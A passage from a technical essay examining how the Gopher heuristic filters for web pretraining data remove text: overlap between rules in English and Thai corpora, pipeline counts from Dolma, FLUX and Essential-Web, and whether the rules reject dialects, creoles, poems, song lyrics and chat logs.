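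A more serious limit for English is that Lucy and colleagues studied only pages that a language classifier had given an English score above 0.5. They acknowledge that this probably excluded some English pages. The *Dolma* team, which used nearly the same threshold on pages from the same years, lost 61.7% of its text by size at this step. Most of that text was presumably in other languages, but any English that the classifier failed to recognise was removed before the Gopher rules were applied. The study's removal rates therefore cover only pages that a classifier had identified as English. The study also tested each of the ten filters separately, so it cannot show how much the Gopher rules would remove after the other steps of a real pipeline.

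### What happened with Thai

*Mangosteen*, the project that adapted the rules for a Thai corpus, looked directly at which rules fail together. Thai is written without spaces between words, so the team used a tokenizer to find the words and a Thai list of stop words. It then ran Dolma's version of the rules on 200,000 documents from Common Crawl. The *Mangosteen* paper lists the ten commonest combinations of broken rules, shown here with the last five merged:

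| Rules that the document broke | Documents | Share of rejected documents |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetic-word rule only | 50,712 | 29.3% |
| Alphabetic words, repeated word sequences | 17,823 | 10.3% |
| Alphabetic words, word length | 17,028 | 9.8% |
| Alphabetic words, word length, repeated word sequences | 12,812 | 7.4% |
| Alphabetic words, word length, repeated word sequences, both duplicate-line limits | 9,103 | 5.3% |
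| Five other combinations, all including alphabetic words | 27,812 | 16.1% |

At least 49% of the rejected documents therefore broke two or more rules. The real share is probably higher, because combinations outside the top ten make up another 22% of rejections. The percentages imply that the rules rejected about 172,900 documents, or 86% of the sample.

The English and Thai figures aren't directly comparable because one rule dominates the Thai results. The alphabetic-word rule appears in all ten combinations and rejected at least 68% of the sample, compared with 3.5% of pages in the English study. When one rule rejects most documents, a document that fails another rule will usually fail that one too. The high overlap in Thai therefore partly reflects a rule that did not suit the language.

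The paper's word-length figures are also inconsistent. The table lists at least 54,600 failures under the word-length rule, but in a separate count of median word lengths, also for 200,000 documents, only about 14,900 fall outside the limits of 3 and 10. The two analyses probably split the text into words differently. Even without the word-length failures, at least 39% of rejected documents broke two or more rules.

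### Why weakly correlated scores can still fail together

The same team found low to moderate correlations between most of the scores behind the rules. Word length correlated more strongly with the share of alphabetic words, as did document length with the number of stop words. The second correlation may arise because short texts have less room for stop words. The team compared the low correlations to Dolma's finding that its filters overlap little, and decided that it could adjust each rule separately.

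This is consistent with the table because correlation and joint failure measure different things. Correlation describes how two scores move together across all documents, while joint failure concerns only the documents beyond both limits. Suppose that 10% of documents are junk and have the lowest scores on two rules, and that the two scores are unrelated among the other documents. If both limits cut off exactly that 10%, every rejected document breaks both rules. Yet the rank correlation over the whole collection is only about 0.27, because the scores are unrelated in the remaining 90%.

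Rules can also reject many of the same documents without being correlated, as long as they reject documents often enough. If one rule rejects 70% of documents and another independently rejects 30%, 21% fail both, which is more than a quarter of all rejected documents. This is close to the Thai case. Correlation is also harder to interpret for the word-length rule, because a document can fail it with words that are too short or too long. A score associated with very short words in some junk and very long words in other junk may show little overall correlation with word length, even if both kinds of junk fail.

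Low correlations between the rules do not show that they remove different documents. To learn how many documents would be kept if one rule's limit were loosened, a developer has to count the documents that fail only that rule.

### How the Thai team changed the rules, and what followed

The team replaced the alphabetic-word rule with a test for Thai letters, looked for ellipses typed as three full stops, and added a rule against truncated pages that contain phrases such as "continue reading". It kept the word-length limits because lowering the maximum made no measurable difference to the text.

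The biggest change was to the minimum length, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. The team used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, as a stand-in for quality, with lower values counting as better. Raising the minimum from 50 words to 171 lowered the median perplexity by about 2%, from 707 to 693, and discarded 31% of the documents that had passed the old limit. With samples this large, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The paper's examples of short documents are better evidence, since they include gambling adverts, login pages and shopping baskets. The team settled on 200 words and says it lacked the resources for the training experiments that would have identified the best value.

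It did test the whole pipeline in stages, training a small model (124 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens after each step. SEA-HELM, the first benchmark in this table, tests Southeast Asian languages, and the scores are averages over several tasks.

| Text after this step | Documents left | SEA-HELM | Thai LLM Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl | 202 million | 7.0 | 2.08 |
| Language identification | 175 million | 9.2 | 2.07 |
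| Quality filters | 35.6 million | 17.6 | 2.50 |
| Removing duplicates | 26.0 million | 12.3 | 2.52 |
| Content filters | 25.1 million | 17.8 | 2.53 |

The quality filters removed 80% of the documents that reached them, and both scores rose. But this step combined the Gopher rules with rules from C4, so the experiment does not show which of them helped. The SEA-HELM score also fell by five points when the team removed duplicates, then recovered after a filter that removed only 3% of the remaining documents. The rise after the quality filters is encouraging, but its exact size means little when the score can swing this much between steps.

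The team also ran the pipeline on the Thai part of FineWeb2, which had already been filtered with an adapted version of the Gopher rules. The pipeline's quality filters removed another 47% of the documents, so a document that passes one project's version of the Gopher rules can have roughly even odds of passing another project's quality filters. After the remaining steps, the model's SEA-HELM score rose from 11.3 to 15.7, and its score on the other benchmark fell from 2.55 to 2.49.

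### Rules in one filter, and filters in one pipeline

The Thai team compared its finding with a broader one from *Dolma*, which compared whole stages of its pipeline: quality filtering, toxicity filtering, and the removal of duplicates. These stages "overlap very little in which texts they remove", so their losses compound. The *Dolma* team had not expected this, and chose a lenient limit for toxic text to keep enough of the corpus. That limit removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, while the strict one would have removed 29.1–34.9%, even though models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better.

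Little overlap between the stages is plausible even with the overlap between rules found in the English study. Several of the Gopher rules depend on how much running prose a page contains. The stages depend on a page's length, whether it is abusive, and whether another site has copied it, which have little to do with each other.

*Dolma* found that its hand-written rules were similarly independent of a model-based quality score. CCNet had already sorted Dolma's documents into three groups by how closely they resembled Wikipedia. The rules left the proportions of the groups unchanged, so they apparently removed Wikipedia-like pages about as readily as the rest. A developer who adds a classifier of this kind after the Gopher rules can therefore expect it to remove a substantial share of the remaining pages.

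### Newer counts

The most recent figures come from the FLUX pipeline, which Gowtham and colleagues ran on 10,000 files from a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. They counted tokens as well as documents, which makes it possible to work out the average size of what each group of rules removed:

| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the Gopher quality rules | 12.6 million | 5.8 billion | about 460 |
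| Removed by the Gopher repetition rules | 14.9 million | 19.4 billion | about 1,300 |
| Kept at the end, before removing duplicates | 37.9 million | 37.6 billion | about 990 |

The quality rules mostly remove short documents, while the repetition rules remove longer documents than the pipeline keeps. The repetition rules therefore remove over three times as much text as all the quality rules together. The length rule is the main source of loss when counting pages, but a discarded 30-word page contains very little text. This may help explain why the Gopher rules removed only 15.2% of the characters in Dolma's web text but rejected 27.7% of the pages in the English study.

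The repetition rules removed 14.9 million documents, but the limit on duplicate paragraphs accounted for only 605 of them. Missing blank lines in the extracted text could explain the low count. The limit may also come late in the order of checks, and because FLUX stops at the first failure, earlier rules could have removed documents that would have failed this one too.

The number of documents credited to each filter depends on the order in which the filters run. *Olmo 3* points out that heuristic filters are commutative, meaning that the same documents survive in any order. Its pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents and ended with 38.7 billion. The English filter ran near the end because it was the slowest step, and it removed only 6.2 billion documents. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), an open corpus built from a pool of similar size, the language filter ran before the document-quality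 filters and removed about 36 billion. Other steps differed too, but much of the gap probably comes from the order, since Olmo's English stop-word filter would already have discarded most pages in other languages.

The quality filters in *Essential-Web v1.0* removed 32.1% of the documents that reached them. Several of their limits are much looser than Gopher's. For example, repeated ten-word sequences may make up as much as 50% of a document's characters, compared with 10% under Gopher's rules. The minimum document length is still 50 words.

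## Do the rules reject dialect and nonstandard spelling?

The stop-word rule requires a page to contain at least two of eight words, spelled exactly as listed. "Da" does not count as "the", and "wi'" does not count as "with", so a page with many such spellings is less likely to pass. This rarely matters for a long page in a dialect of English, because two of the eight words almost always appear in standard form. It matters more for short pages and for English-based creoles, which are languages that arose from contact between English speakers and speakers of other languages and take most of their vocabulary from English.

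### What respelling does to the counts

Each of the eight words has a respelling or a substitute in at least one variety:

| Stop word | Nonstandard forms |
|---|---|
| the | *di* (Jamaican Patois), *da* (Hawaiian Creole) |
| be | left out in *fi happy*, "to be happy" (Jamaican Patois) |
| to | *tae* (Scots), *fi* (Jamaican Patois) |
| of | *o'* (Scots) |
| and | *an'* (Scots), *an* (Hawaiian Creole), *&* (tweets) |
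| that | *dat* (several varieties), *weh* (Jamaican Patois) |
| have | *hae* (Scots), *haffi*, "have to" (Jamaican Patois) |
| with | *wi'* (Scots), *wit* (African American Language), *wid* (Jamaican Patois) |

Grammar also raises the count in some cases and lowers it in others. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many African Americans and some other people speak. Its auxiliary "finna" replaces "going to" and so removes a "to". Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, trace "finna" to "fixing to". AAL also adds a "be" when it marks habitual actions, as in "He be driving", an example from Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*. Standard English would have "drives" or "is" there, and neither is on the list.

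Clipped spellings can also lower the mean word length, but usually not by much. When the code splits text at spaces, an apostrophe counts as a character, so "an'" is as long as "and". Some dialect spellings are longer than the standard ones, such as "tae" for "to". The ferry paragraph has a mean of 4.05 characters per word, so its words would have to lose more than one character each, on average, to fall below the minimum of 3.

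### A stanza of Burns

The first stanza of Burns's *To a Mouse* (1785) shows how close a text can come to failing:

| Line | Words | Stop words | Respelled stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wee, sleekit, cow'rin, tim'rous beastie, | 5 | | |
| O, what a panic's in thy breastie! | 7 | | |
| Thou need na start awa sae hasty, | 7 | | |
| Wi' bickering brattle! | 3 | | *wi'* |
| I wad be laith to rin an' chase thee, | 9 | *be, to* | *an'* |
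| Wi' murd'ring pattle! | 3 | | *wi'* |

The stanza has 34 words and passes the stop-word rule with exactly two stop words, the minimum. It would have four if "and" and "with" were in standard spelling. If Burns had also written "tae" for "to", only "be" would remain and the stanza would fail. Its mean word length is 159 / 34, or 4.68, well above the minimum.

The stanza would still fail as a separate document because it is 16 words short of the minimum length. (It has 35 words in *Poems by Robert Burns*, the text the Robert Burns World Federation presents, because that text prints "panic 's" with a space.) The second stanza brings the total to 61 words and adds "that", so the two together pass both rules, even if "to" is spelled "tae". The third adds "the", so after 96 words the poem has four different stop words, although Burns has respelled "and" and "with" every time.

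Apostrophes can lower the share of words that contain letters in software that counts punctuation marks as words, as DataTrove does. A tokenizer that splits off contractions and ordinary punctuation produces 82 tokens from the first two stanzas, of which 65, or 79%, contain letters. This is just below the 80% minimum. If the tokenizer also splits off the apostrophes at the ends of "wi'" and "an'", the share drops to 75%. The verse's commas and exclamation marks lower the share most, but the Scots spelling lowers it further.

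### African American Language

Blodgett and O'Connor quote two tweets that would fail the rules even with standard spelling. The first, "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", has seven words and no stop words. Changing "den" to "then" and "finna" to "going to" would add only one stop word, "to", and the tweet would still fail both the length rule and the stop-word rule. The second begins "he woke af smart af educated af" and continues in the same way for 18 words, counting an ampersand. It also has no stop words, and spelling out "and" would add only one.

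Longer sentences are more likely to pass the stop-word rule. One text that Deas and colleagues found in the C4 corpus contains the phrase "wit jack and the mob for the longest". "Wit" does not count as "with", but "and" and "the" are enough to pass. A forum post they quote, "Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!", also passes because it contains "be" and "that". Native speakers thought the group of texts it comes from was probably not written by AAL speakers, so an imitation of the dialect can pass too.

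### Jamaican Patois and other creoles

The risk is higher for creoles. Jamaican Patois has no widely used standard spelling, and speakers mix it with English to different degrees. Armstrong, Hewitt and Manning (2022), in *JamPatoisNLI*, a dataset for testing language models on Patois, give the same sentence in three registers. The last two columns are calculated here, splitting at spaces:

| Register | Sentence | Mean word length | Stop words |
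|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest from English | Me a nyam di bickle weh dem gi mi. | 2.89 | none |
| Intermediate | Me a eat di food weh dem gi mi. | 2.56 | none |
| Jamaican Standard English | I'm eating the food that they gave me. | 3.88 | *the, that* |

A whole page written like the first two sentences would fail both the word-length rule and the stop-word rule. But these are single sentences made up mostly of short pronouns and particles, and longer passages have more normal average word lengths. Armstrong and colleagues also quote a 29-word passage about tourists returning to Jamaica, which includes "Mi frighten fi see how di beach full". Less than a third of its vocabulary is strictly non-English and its mean word length is 3.93, but it contains none of the eight stop words. Changing "di" to "the" and "fi" to "to" would give it two.

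Their dataset pairs each existing text, usually a tweet, with a new sentence by Armstrong, a native speaker. They print five randomly chosen pairs. The five existing texts total 54 words and contain three of the stop words, "that", "the" and "and", because their writers mix English and Patois spellings. One text has both "that" and "haffi". Armstrong's five sentences total 38 words and contain no stop words.

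Adding the 29-word passage to Armstrong's five sentences gives 67 words with a mean length of 4.04 characters, almost the same as the ferry paragraph. This text passes every Gopher rule in the table except the stop-word rule. Nobody wrote it as a single document, but it shows that consistent Patois spelling can by itself cause a rejection.

A Hawaiian Creole text that Deas and colleagues found in C4 follows the same pattern. It includes "An make us shame cuz we no mo husban", where "An" corresponds to "and". The next sentence has "Dat" for "that" and "da" for "the". The two sentences contain 18 words and no stop words.

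The available examples of Nigerian Pidgin are too short to show whether a full page would pass the rules. The encyclopedia article *Nigerian Pidgin* gives phrases such as "We dey foh London", where "dey" is a form of the verb "to be". Deas and colleagues quote a few lines of song lyrics from C4 that look like Nigerian Pidgin and contain no stop words. The repeated phrase "catch am" accounts for more than a third of the letters, so the lines would also fail the repetition rules.

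### How much standard spelling does a page need?

The earlier formula for the chance of failing the stop-word rule can be adapted to respelling. Suppose that a writer leaves a share q of the eight words in standard spelling, so that each word's frequency pᵢ becomes q × pᵢ. The chance of finding fewer than two different stop words is then:

| Share in standard spelling | 50 words | 200 words | 500 words |
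|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Half | 8.5% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| A quarter | 39% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| A tenth | 80% | 17% | 0.4% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each respelling is treated as a separate random choice, as in this calculation, even a writer who respells nine out of ten stop words is very likely to pass at 500 words. But people tend to spell a given word the same way each time, so the result for a long page depends on whether at least two of the eight words keep their standard form. Burns leaves "the", "to", "be" and "that" alone, so his longer poems should pass easily. A Patois writer who always uses "di", "fi", "weh" and "wid" must get the two words from "and", "of", "be" and "have", or from English elsewhere on the page, such as an introduction or a copyright notice, if the extractor leaves it in.

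### Many posts are too short for spelling to matter

Deas and colleagues report the average length of the texts in their samples, presumably in words or tokens:

| Sample | Average length |
|---|---|
| Web documents classified as AAL | 509.8 |
| Web documents classified as White Mainstream English | 784.7 |
| Hip hop lyrics | 441.0 |
| Dialogue by AAL speakers | 59.9 |
| Tweets classified as AAL | 19.7 |

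The average tweet is less than half the 50-word minimum, and none of these tweets could pass as a separate document. They date from 2013, when Twitter allowed 140 characters, and 50 words with an average length of three characters, the lowest the rules allow, need 199 characters including spaces. Blodgett and O'Connor found that 41.7% of the tweets associated with African Americans in the same collection had five tokens or fewer.

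However, a page can contain many posts, and three average tweets together would pass the length rule. The web documents classified as AAL are shorter than the others but still average about ten times the minimum length, so a typical one is unlikely to fail either the length rule or the stop-word rule.

### Word blocklists

Discussions of dialect loss often treat word blocklists, language identification and the Gopher rules as one problem. The evidence for each is quite different.

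The largest measured loss comes from a blocklist. C4 dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the filter removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Clusters of largely sexual content made up only 31% of a sample of the discarded pages.

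A later count by Deas and colleagues is consistent with this. They found 447,032 AAL documents in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%, while the corpus as a whole shrank by about 8%.

Both studies used the classifier from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). It learned which words were common in tweets from neighbourhoods with different racial compositions, and it is much less reliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three AAL speakers to check documents that the classifier had labelled AAL. The speakers confirmed features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence, and the share was lowest where its confidence was highest. Many of the documents in which they did not confirm such features were lists of search terms and rap artists' names.

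These errors make the exact percentages uncertain, but the gap is probably too large to be due entirely to misclassification. The errors would matter even more in a study of the Gopher rules, because the stop-word rule is supposed to remove keyword lists. A test that relied on this classifier alone could count correctly discarded spam as lost dialect.

### Language identification

There is also direct evidence on language identification, but most of it concerns very short texts. Blodgett and O'Connor ran four identifiers on 20,000 tweets, half of them associated with African Americans and half with white Americans. Almost all were in English. The table gives the percentage that each system identified correctly:

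| System | Up to 5 tokens: African American / white | Over 15 tokens: African American / white |
|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 / 70.8 | 96.2 / 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 / 77.9 | 98.0 / 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 / 94.2 | 99.5 / 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 / 73.7 | 98.5 / 95.1 |

One of the four systems, langid.py, classified both AAL tweets quoted earlier as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. Most of the gaps shrink as tweets get longer, and the gap for Twitter's system reverses. The length rule requires at least 50 words, which is more than almost any of these tweets contain, so the systems would probably make fewer mistakes on documents that pass it.

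The *Dolma* team tested its pipeline's classifier on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from nine countries. *Dolma* reports that the classifier recognised every document as English at the team's threshold of 0.5, and that most still passed at 0.9. This is reassuring for national varieties, but it is little evidence of how the classifier treats creoles or informal online spelling.

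### What Data Caricatures tested

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters on AAL. They selected RedPajama-v2 web documents that the dialect classifier had confidently labelled AAL, and an equal number labelled White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAL documents.

Eleven of the filters were more likely to keep AAL from dialogue transcripts than from either lyrics or tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The study reports these results in standard deviations from each filter's average, so they show which texts a filter is more likely to keep, but not what percentage it would discard.

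All 16 filters are trained models, and none is a Gopher rule. They include language and toxicity classifiers, classifiers that compare a page with Wikipedia or other selected text, and large language models that rate quality. The study therefore provides only indirect evidence about the Gopher rules, but it supports the concern that led Rae and colleagues to avoid trained classifiers. Testing the Gopher rules on the same documents would have been fairly easy, because RedPajama-v2 already includes many of the measurements needed.

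The study also measured how much AAL is in 12 pretraining corpora, which gives a little more indirect evidence:

| Corpus | Documents classified as AAL | Relevant filtering |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% | Gopher rules |
| Dolma | 0.12% | Gopher rules |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% | No Gopher rules |
| C4 | 0.07% | Blocklist |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | Gopher rules |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | FineWeb, then a classifier for educational value |

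RefinedWeb and Dolma, which use the Gopher rules, have as large a share of AAL as C4 without its blocklist. This suggests that the rules needn't remove most AAL. FineWeb also uses the rules and has only a quarter as much, but the corpora differ in too many other ways to say why. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, so comparing the two shows the effect of selecting for educational value, which reduced the share of AAL by a factor of about 30. There is no similar pair of corpora with and without the Gopher rules.

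### Are the rules biased against dialect?

The rule is arguably biased because two equally good pages can have different chances of passing based on spelling alone. In the calculation above, a 50-word page is about 150 times as likely to fail if the writer keeps the standard spelling of only a quarter of the stop words instead of all of them. The rule also favours writing that is closer to standard English. In the Patois examples, the Jamaican Standard English sentence passes the stop-word rule and the other two fail, so a corpus could keep some writing by Jamaicans while losing the most distinctive Patois.

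Two words out of eight is a very low bar for long documents in AAL or Burns's Scots, because a page of several hundred words would have to avoid nearly every standard form to fail. Lucy and colleagues also found no sign of a broad penalty on informal writing, since individuals' websites lost slightly fewer pages than organisations', although they did not measure dialect. No published study seems to have run the Gopher rules on a collection of dialect text, so the size of any bias is unknown. For dialects of English it is probably small and mostly confined to short pages.

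The reply is much weaker for creoles with consistent spelling, since a longer page doesn't help if the writer never uses the standard forms. Whether rejecting these pages is a mistake depends partly on whether the creole belongs in an English corpus. *FineWeb2* says one purpose of a stop-word filter is to catch text "whose language was misclassified", and a developer could reasonably count Patois as such text. Text in a smaller language is often mislabeled as a larger, related language. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for difficult cases of language identification, describes this as one of the most frequent errors in web corpora.

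A multilingual pipeline could collect these pages separately, but only if its software recognises the language. In the benchmark *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), most of the language identifiers score zero on Krio, an English-based creole of Sierra Leone, while one scores 0.99. A pipeline that uses one of the zero-scoring identifiers is unlikely to add a Krio page to a Krio corpus after the stop-word rule removes it from the English one.

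## What happens to poems, song lyrics, chat logs and lists?

Poems, lyrics, chat logs and lists tend to have short lines and few function words (such as "the" and "of"), but they fail the rules in different ways. Poems and songs mostly fail because they are short or repeat lines, chat logs because of their timestamps and channel names, and lists for several reasons at once.

No published study seems to have run the Gopher rules on a collection of poems, song lyrics, chat logs or lists. Most of the figures below therefore come from calculations on single texts, split into words at spaces unless otherwise stated.

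### Short poems

William Carlos Williams's "The Red Wheelbarrow" (1923) has 16 words with a mean length of 4.56 characters. It contains "with" and "the", exactly the two stop words it needs, and has no bullets, hash signs or ellipses. The length rule is the only one it fails. (On a very literal reading it also breaks a repetition limit. If the most frequent four-word sequence counts even when it occurs only once, any four words of this poem hold about a quarter of its letters, and the limit is 16%. But the length rule has already removed any text short enough for this to matter.)

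Poems in some short forms can't meet the 50-word minimum on their own, because a poem can't have more words than syllables. A haiku of 17 syllables has at most 17 words, and a limerick of about 39 syllables has at most about 39. A sonnet has 14 lines, so at eight words a line it has 112 words and passes.

Most published poems also reach the 50-word minimum. Bhyravajjula, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *so much depends / upon / a whitespace*, found a mean of 38.1 lines in 19,457 poems from the website of the Poetry Foundation, an American non-profit. A poem of that length needs only 1.3 words a line to reach 50. Poems posted for feedback on a Reddit forum averaged 26.5 lines and would need 1.9 words a line. Poems the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 10.5 and 12.5 lines and would need between four and five. Each collection presumably includes many poems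 much shorter than its average.

A short poem is also rarely the only text on its page. "The Red Wheelbarrow" needs another 34 words to reach the minimum length, and a title, a date and a two-sentence note about Williams would supply them. Whether a short poem passes can therefore depend on whether the extractor leaves in some of the surrounding text.

Some poets put spaces inside words, which can make a poem fail the word-length rule because software that splits text at whitespace counts each separated letter as a word. Suppose a poem has 60 words with a mean length of 4.05 characters, the same as the ferry paragraph, and the poet spaces out five six-letter words. The software now counts 55 ordinary words and 30 single letters, so the mean is 243 / 85, or 2.86, below the minimum of 3. Indentation has no effect, because the software ignores how much whitespace there is.

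### Refrains

A villanelle is a poem of 19 lines in which the first line returns as lines 6, 12 and 18, and the third returns as lines 9, 15 and 19. If the refrains return word for word, six of the 19 lines, or 31.6%, are copies of earlier ones, which exceeds the 30% limit on duplicate lines. *stages.text.filters.heuristic filter*, a page of NVIDIA's toolkit documentation, defines the rule this way, so the filter discards a document if deleting the duplicates cuts its line count by more than 30%. Dolma's code also counts the first appearance of each refrain, which gives 8 of 19 lines, or 42%.

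Adding a title is enough to meet the line limit, since it makes the fraction 6 / 20, exactly 30%, which passes. However, duplicate lines may also contain no more than 20% of a document's characters, and a title hardly lowers that share. If all lines are equally long, the untitled page needs 11 more lines' worth of different text to reach 20%.

Changes in punctuation can also help a poem pass, because the software compares lines character by character. In Dylan Thomas's "Do not go gentle into that good night" (1951), the first refrain ends in a comma in line 1 and in a full stop the three other times it appears. Line 1 therefore doesn't match the later versions, and the poem has five duplicate lines, or 26%, which passes the line limit. Those five lines contain about 24% of the characters, so the poem fails the character limit. Elizabeth Bishop's "One Art" (1976) passes both. She changes one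 refrain each time it appears. The other ends in a semicolon the first time and has new wording the last time, so the poem has only one duplicate in 19 lines.

The limits on repeated word sequences are harder to meet when the software ignores punctuation. A villanelle with exact refrains and eight words per line has 152 words. If only the later copies count, 48 of those words, or 32%, belong to repeated sequences of five to eight words. The limits for those lengths fall from 15% to 12%, so the poem fails four of them as well as the two line limits. It would need about 250 words of other text on the page to pass them all. Dolma's method of counting sequences gives lower figures (22% for five-word sequences and 5.5% for eight-word ones), but the poem still fails the limits for five and six words.

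Whether other poetic forms pass depends on how much of each line they repeat. In a strict pantoum, the second and fourth lines of each stanza return in the next, and the last stanza brings back the remaining lines from the first, so every line appears twice and half the lines are duplicates. *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (Walsh, Preus and Antoniak, 2024), a study of how well language models recognise poetic forms, mentions a pantoum by Natalie Diaz that repeats its lines only approximately and so could pass. A sestina repeats six words at the ends of its lines in a fixed pattern. It is as strict a form as the villanelle, but it normally passes because the repetition rules don't count repeated single words.

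Blank lines can also make a poem fail even if it repeats no verse. Eight couplets separated by blank lines have 16 lines of verse and seven blank lines. If the software includes blank lines in the line count and treats them as duplicates of each other, the duplicate fraction is 7 / 23, or 30.4%.

### Choruses

Song lyrics usually have enough words to pass. The hip hop lyrics that Deas and colleagues sampled averaged 441 words. The chorus is the problem, because many lyrics pages print it in full every time it repeats.

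Suppose a song has V lines of verse, all different, and a chorus of C lines that appears k times. If all the lines are equally long, the share of the text in later copies of the chorus is

(k − 1)C / (V + kC)

The next table shows how many verse lines a song needs per chorus line to stay within three of the limits. It assumes the chorus has at least ten words and counts only the copies after the first.

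| Times the chorus appears | Duplicate lines (30%) | Characters in duplicate lines (20%) | Characters in repeated ten-word sequences (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 26 |

A song with a four-line chorus that appears three times would therefore need 68 lines of verse to pass the last limit, and few songs have that many. If the song has three eight-line verses, the second and third choruses make up 8 of its 36 lines, or 22% of the text. It passes the limit on duplicate lines but fails the other two. At six words a line, Dolma's method also gives about 22% for ten-word sequences, so the song fails under that method too.

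A single repeated line is less likely to get a text rejected. If a ballad has four-line stanzas that all end in the same refrain, duplicates always make up less than 25% of its lines, so it passes the limit on duplicate lines at any length. But it fails the 20% limit on characters in duplicate lines once it has six stanzas.

Whether a song passes the filter depends more on the page's layout than on the songwriting. The same song passes all three limits if a lyrics site prints the chorus once and writes only "Chorus" for each repeat, but fails them if the page prints the chorus in full after every verse, as a hymn page might.

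Song lyrics with repeated choruses are probably the clearest case of good writing that the repetition rules reject by design. Rae and colleagues meant the rules to remove uninformative text, and they also suspected that language models repeated themselves partly because their training text was repetitive. A developer could reasonably want fewer repeated choruses in a corpus, but the rules discard whole documents, so they remove the verses as well.

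### Lines that trail off

Under the 30% limit on lines that end in an ellipsis, a 19-line poem fails with six such lines, and a sonnet with five. The separate limit of one ellipsis for every ten words is much harder to reach. If a share f of the lines end in an ellipsis and the lines average w words, the ratio of ellipses to words is f / w. At six words a line, a poem at the 30% line limit has a ratio of only 5%. The ratio limit is stricter only when lines average fewer than three words.

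In Dolma's code neither limit applies to ellipses typed as three full stops, which it does not recognise.

### When the extractor loses the line breaks

All the line-based calculations depend on the extractor keeping line breaks. DeepMind wrote Gopher's scraper to preserve line breaks and bullets, but other extractors often discard them.

Bhyravajjula and colleagues compared extracted text with screenshots of 76 poems to check whether each extraction program kept the line breaks and vertical gaps. They took Trafilatura's settings from DataTrove's code and Resiliparse's from Dolma's.

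| Extractor | Line breaks correct | Vertical space correct |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 63% | 72% |
| Trafilatura | 34% | 0% |
| jusText | 34% | 0% |

The test was strict, since at least two of the researchers judged each poem and any disagreement counted as an error. It also cannot show how often an extractor drops a poem altogether, because the researchers gave the extractors only the part of the page that held the poem and turned off jusText's usual check for stop words.

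Losing its line breaks can help a poem pass the filter or cause it to fail. If an extractor runs a villanelle together into one line, the poem has no duplicate lines left, although the limits on repeated word sequences still apply. But if a poem that ends in an ellipsis is run together, 100% of its lines now end in an ellipsis, even if only one did before.

Dolma's C4 rule, which removes paragraphs without closing punctuation, may do more harm to poems that keep their line breaks. If each line counts as a paragraph, most lines of most poems break the rule. Bhyravajjula and colleagues found that only 10.1% of lines in free verse (verse without regular metre) end in a full stop and another 0.9% in a question mark. A further 12.6% end in a comma, which does not close a sentence. The rule could therefore delete nearly nine-tenths of a free-verse poem, and the remaining lines might total fewer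 than 50 words.

### How much poetry reaches training data?

A lot of poetry gets into training data, though not always as web pages. Walsh and colleagues searched Dolma for lines from more than 4,100 poems and found at least one line from about 43% of them. Bhyravajjula and colleagues later repeated the search with a random sample of 3,692 poems and found lines from 42.5%.

These figures do not measure what the filters rejected. A poem may also be missing because no crawler visited its page or because it is still in copyright. *Dolma* says that some text used to train other models could not go into an open corpus because nobody could acquire or redistribute it.

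The search method also misses the poems most at risk. To avoid chance matches, Walsh and colleagues skipped lines of fewer than four words. No line of "The Red Wheelbarrow" has more than three, so their search would have reported the poem as absent whether or not Dolma contained it.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 had memorised the poems. They gave it each poem's title, author and first line, asked for the next five lines, and counted the poem as memorised if any five words in a row matched. GPT-4 had memorised 41% of the poems. Dolma contained only 46% of those, so about 22% of all the poems were memorised but missing from Dolma. Walsh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned some of these from collections of published books.

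If short lines were the main thing keeping poems out of Dolma, prose poems, which have no line breaks, should turn up more often than verse. In the part of Dolma from Common Crawl, the search found 38% of prose poems, near the bottom of the range for the 13 most common forms (35% to 47%). In the part from C4, it found 20%, the lowest share of any of these forms. This suggests that other causes, probably including copyright, matter more than line length. It isn't strong evidence, because prose poems also have fewer and longer strings for the search to match.

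Many poems reached Dolma by routes where web-page rules matter less. Its largest sources of poems were these:

| Website | Poems with at least one line found |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 740 |
| Reddit | 733 |
| Google Books | 545 |
| engpoetry.com | 477 |
| Project Gutenberg | 431 |
| poets.org | 256 |

GitHub hosts mainly software, Project Gutenberg offers free e-books, and poets.org belongs to the Academy of American Poets. Dolma collects code, social media and public-domain books as separate sources, so a poem whose own web page is filtered out may still enter the corpus inside a book or a file on GitHub. The whole poem usually gets in. When the search found one line of a poem, it was likely to find all the others somewhere in Dolma.

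This protects famous old poems better than new ones. A villanelle that exists only on its author's website has no second route.

### Chat logs

In a saved chat, each line often begins with the time and the sender's name. Splitting at spaces, the time is a word without letters and the name is a word with letters. If the message itself has m ordinary words, the line's alphabetic share is

(m + 1) / (m + 2)

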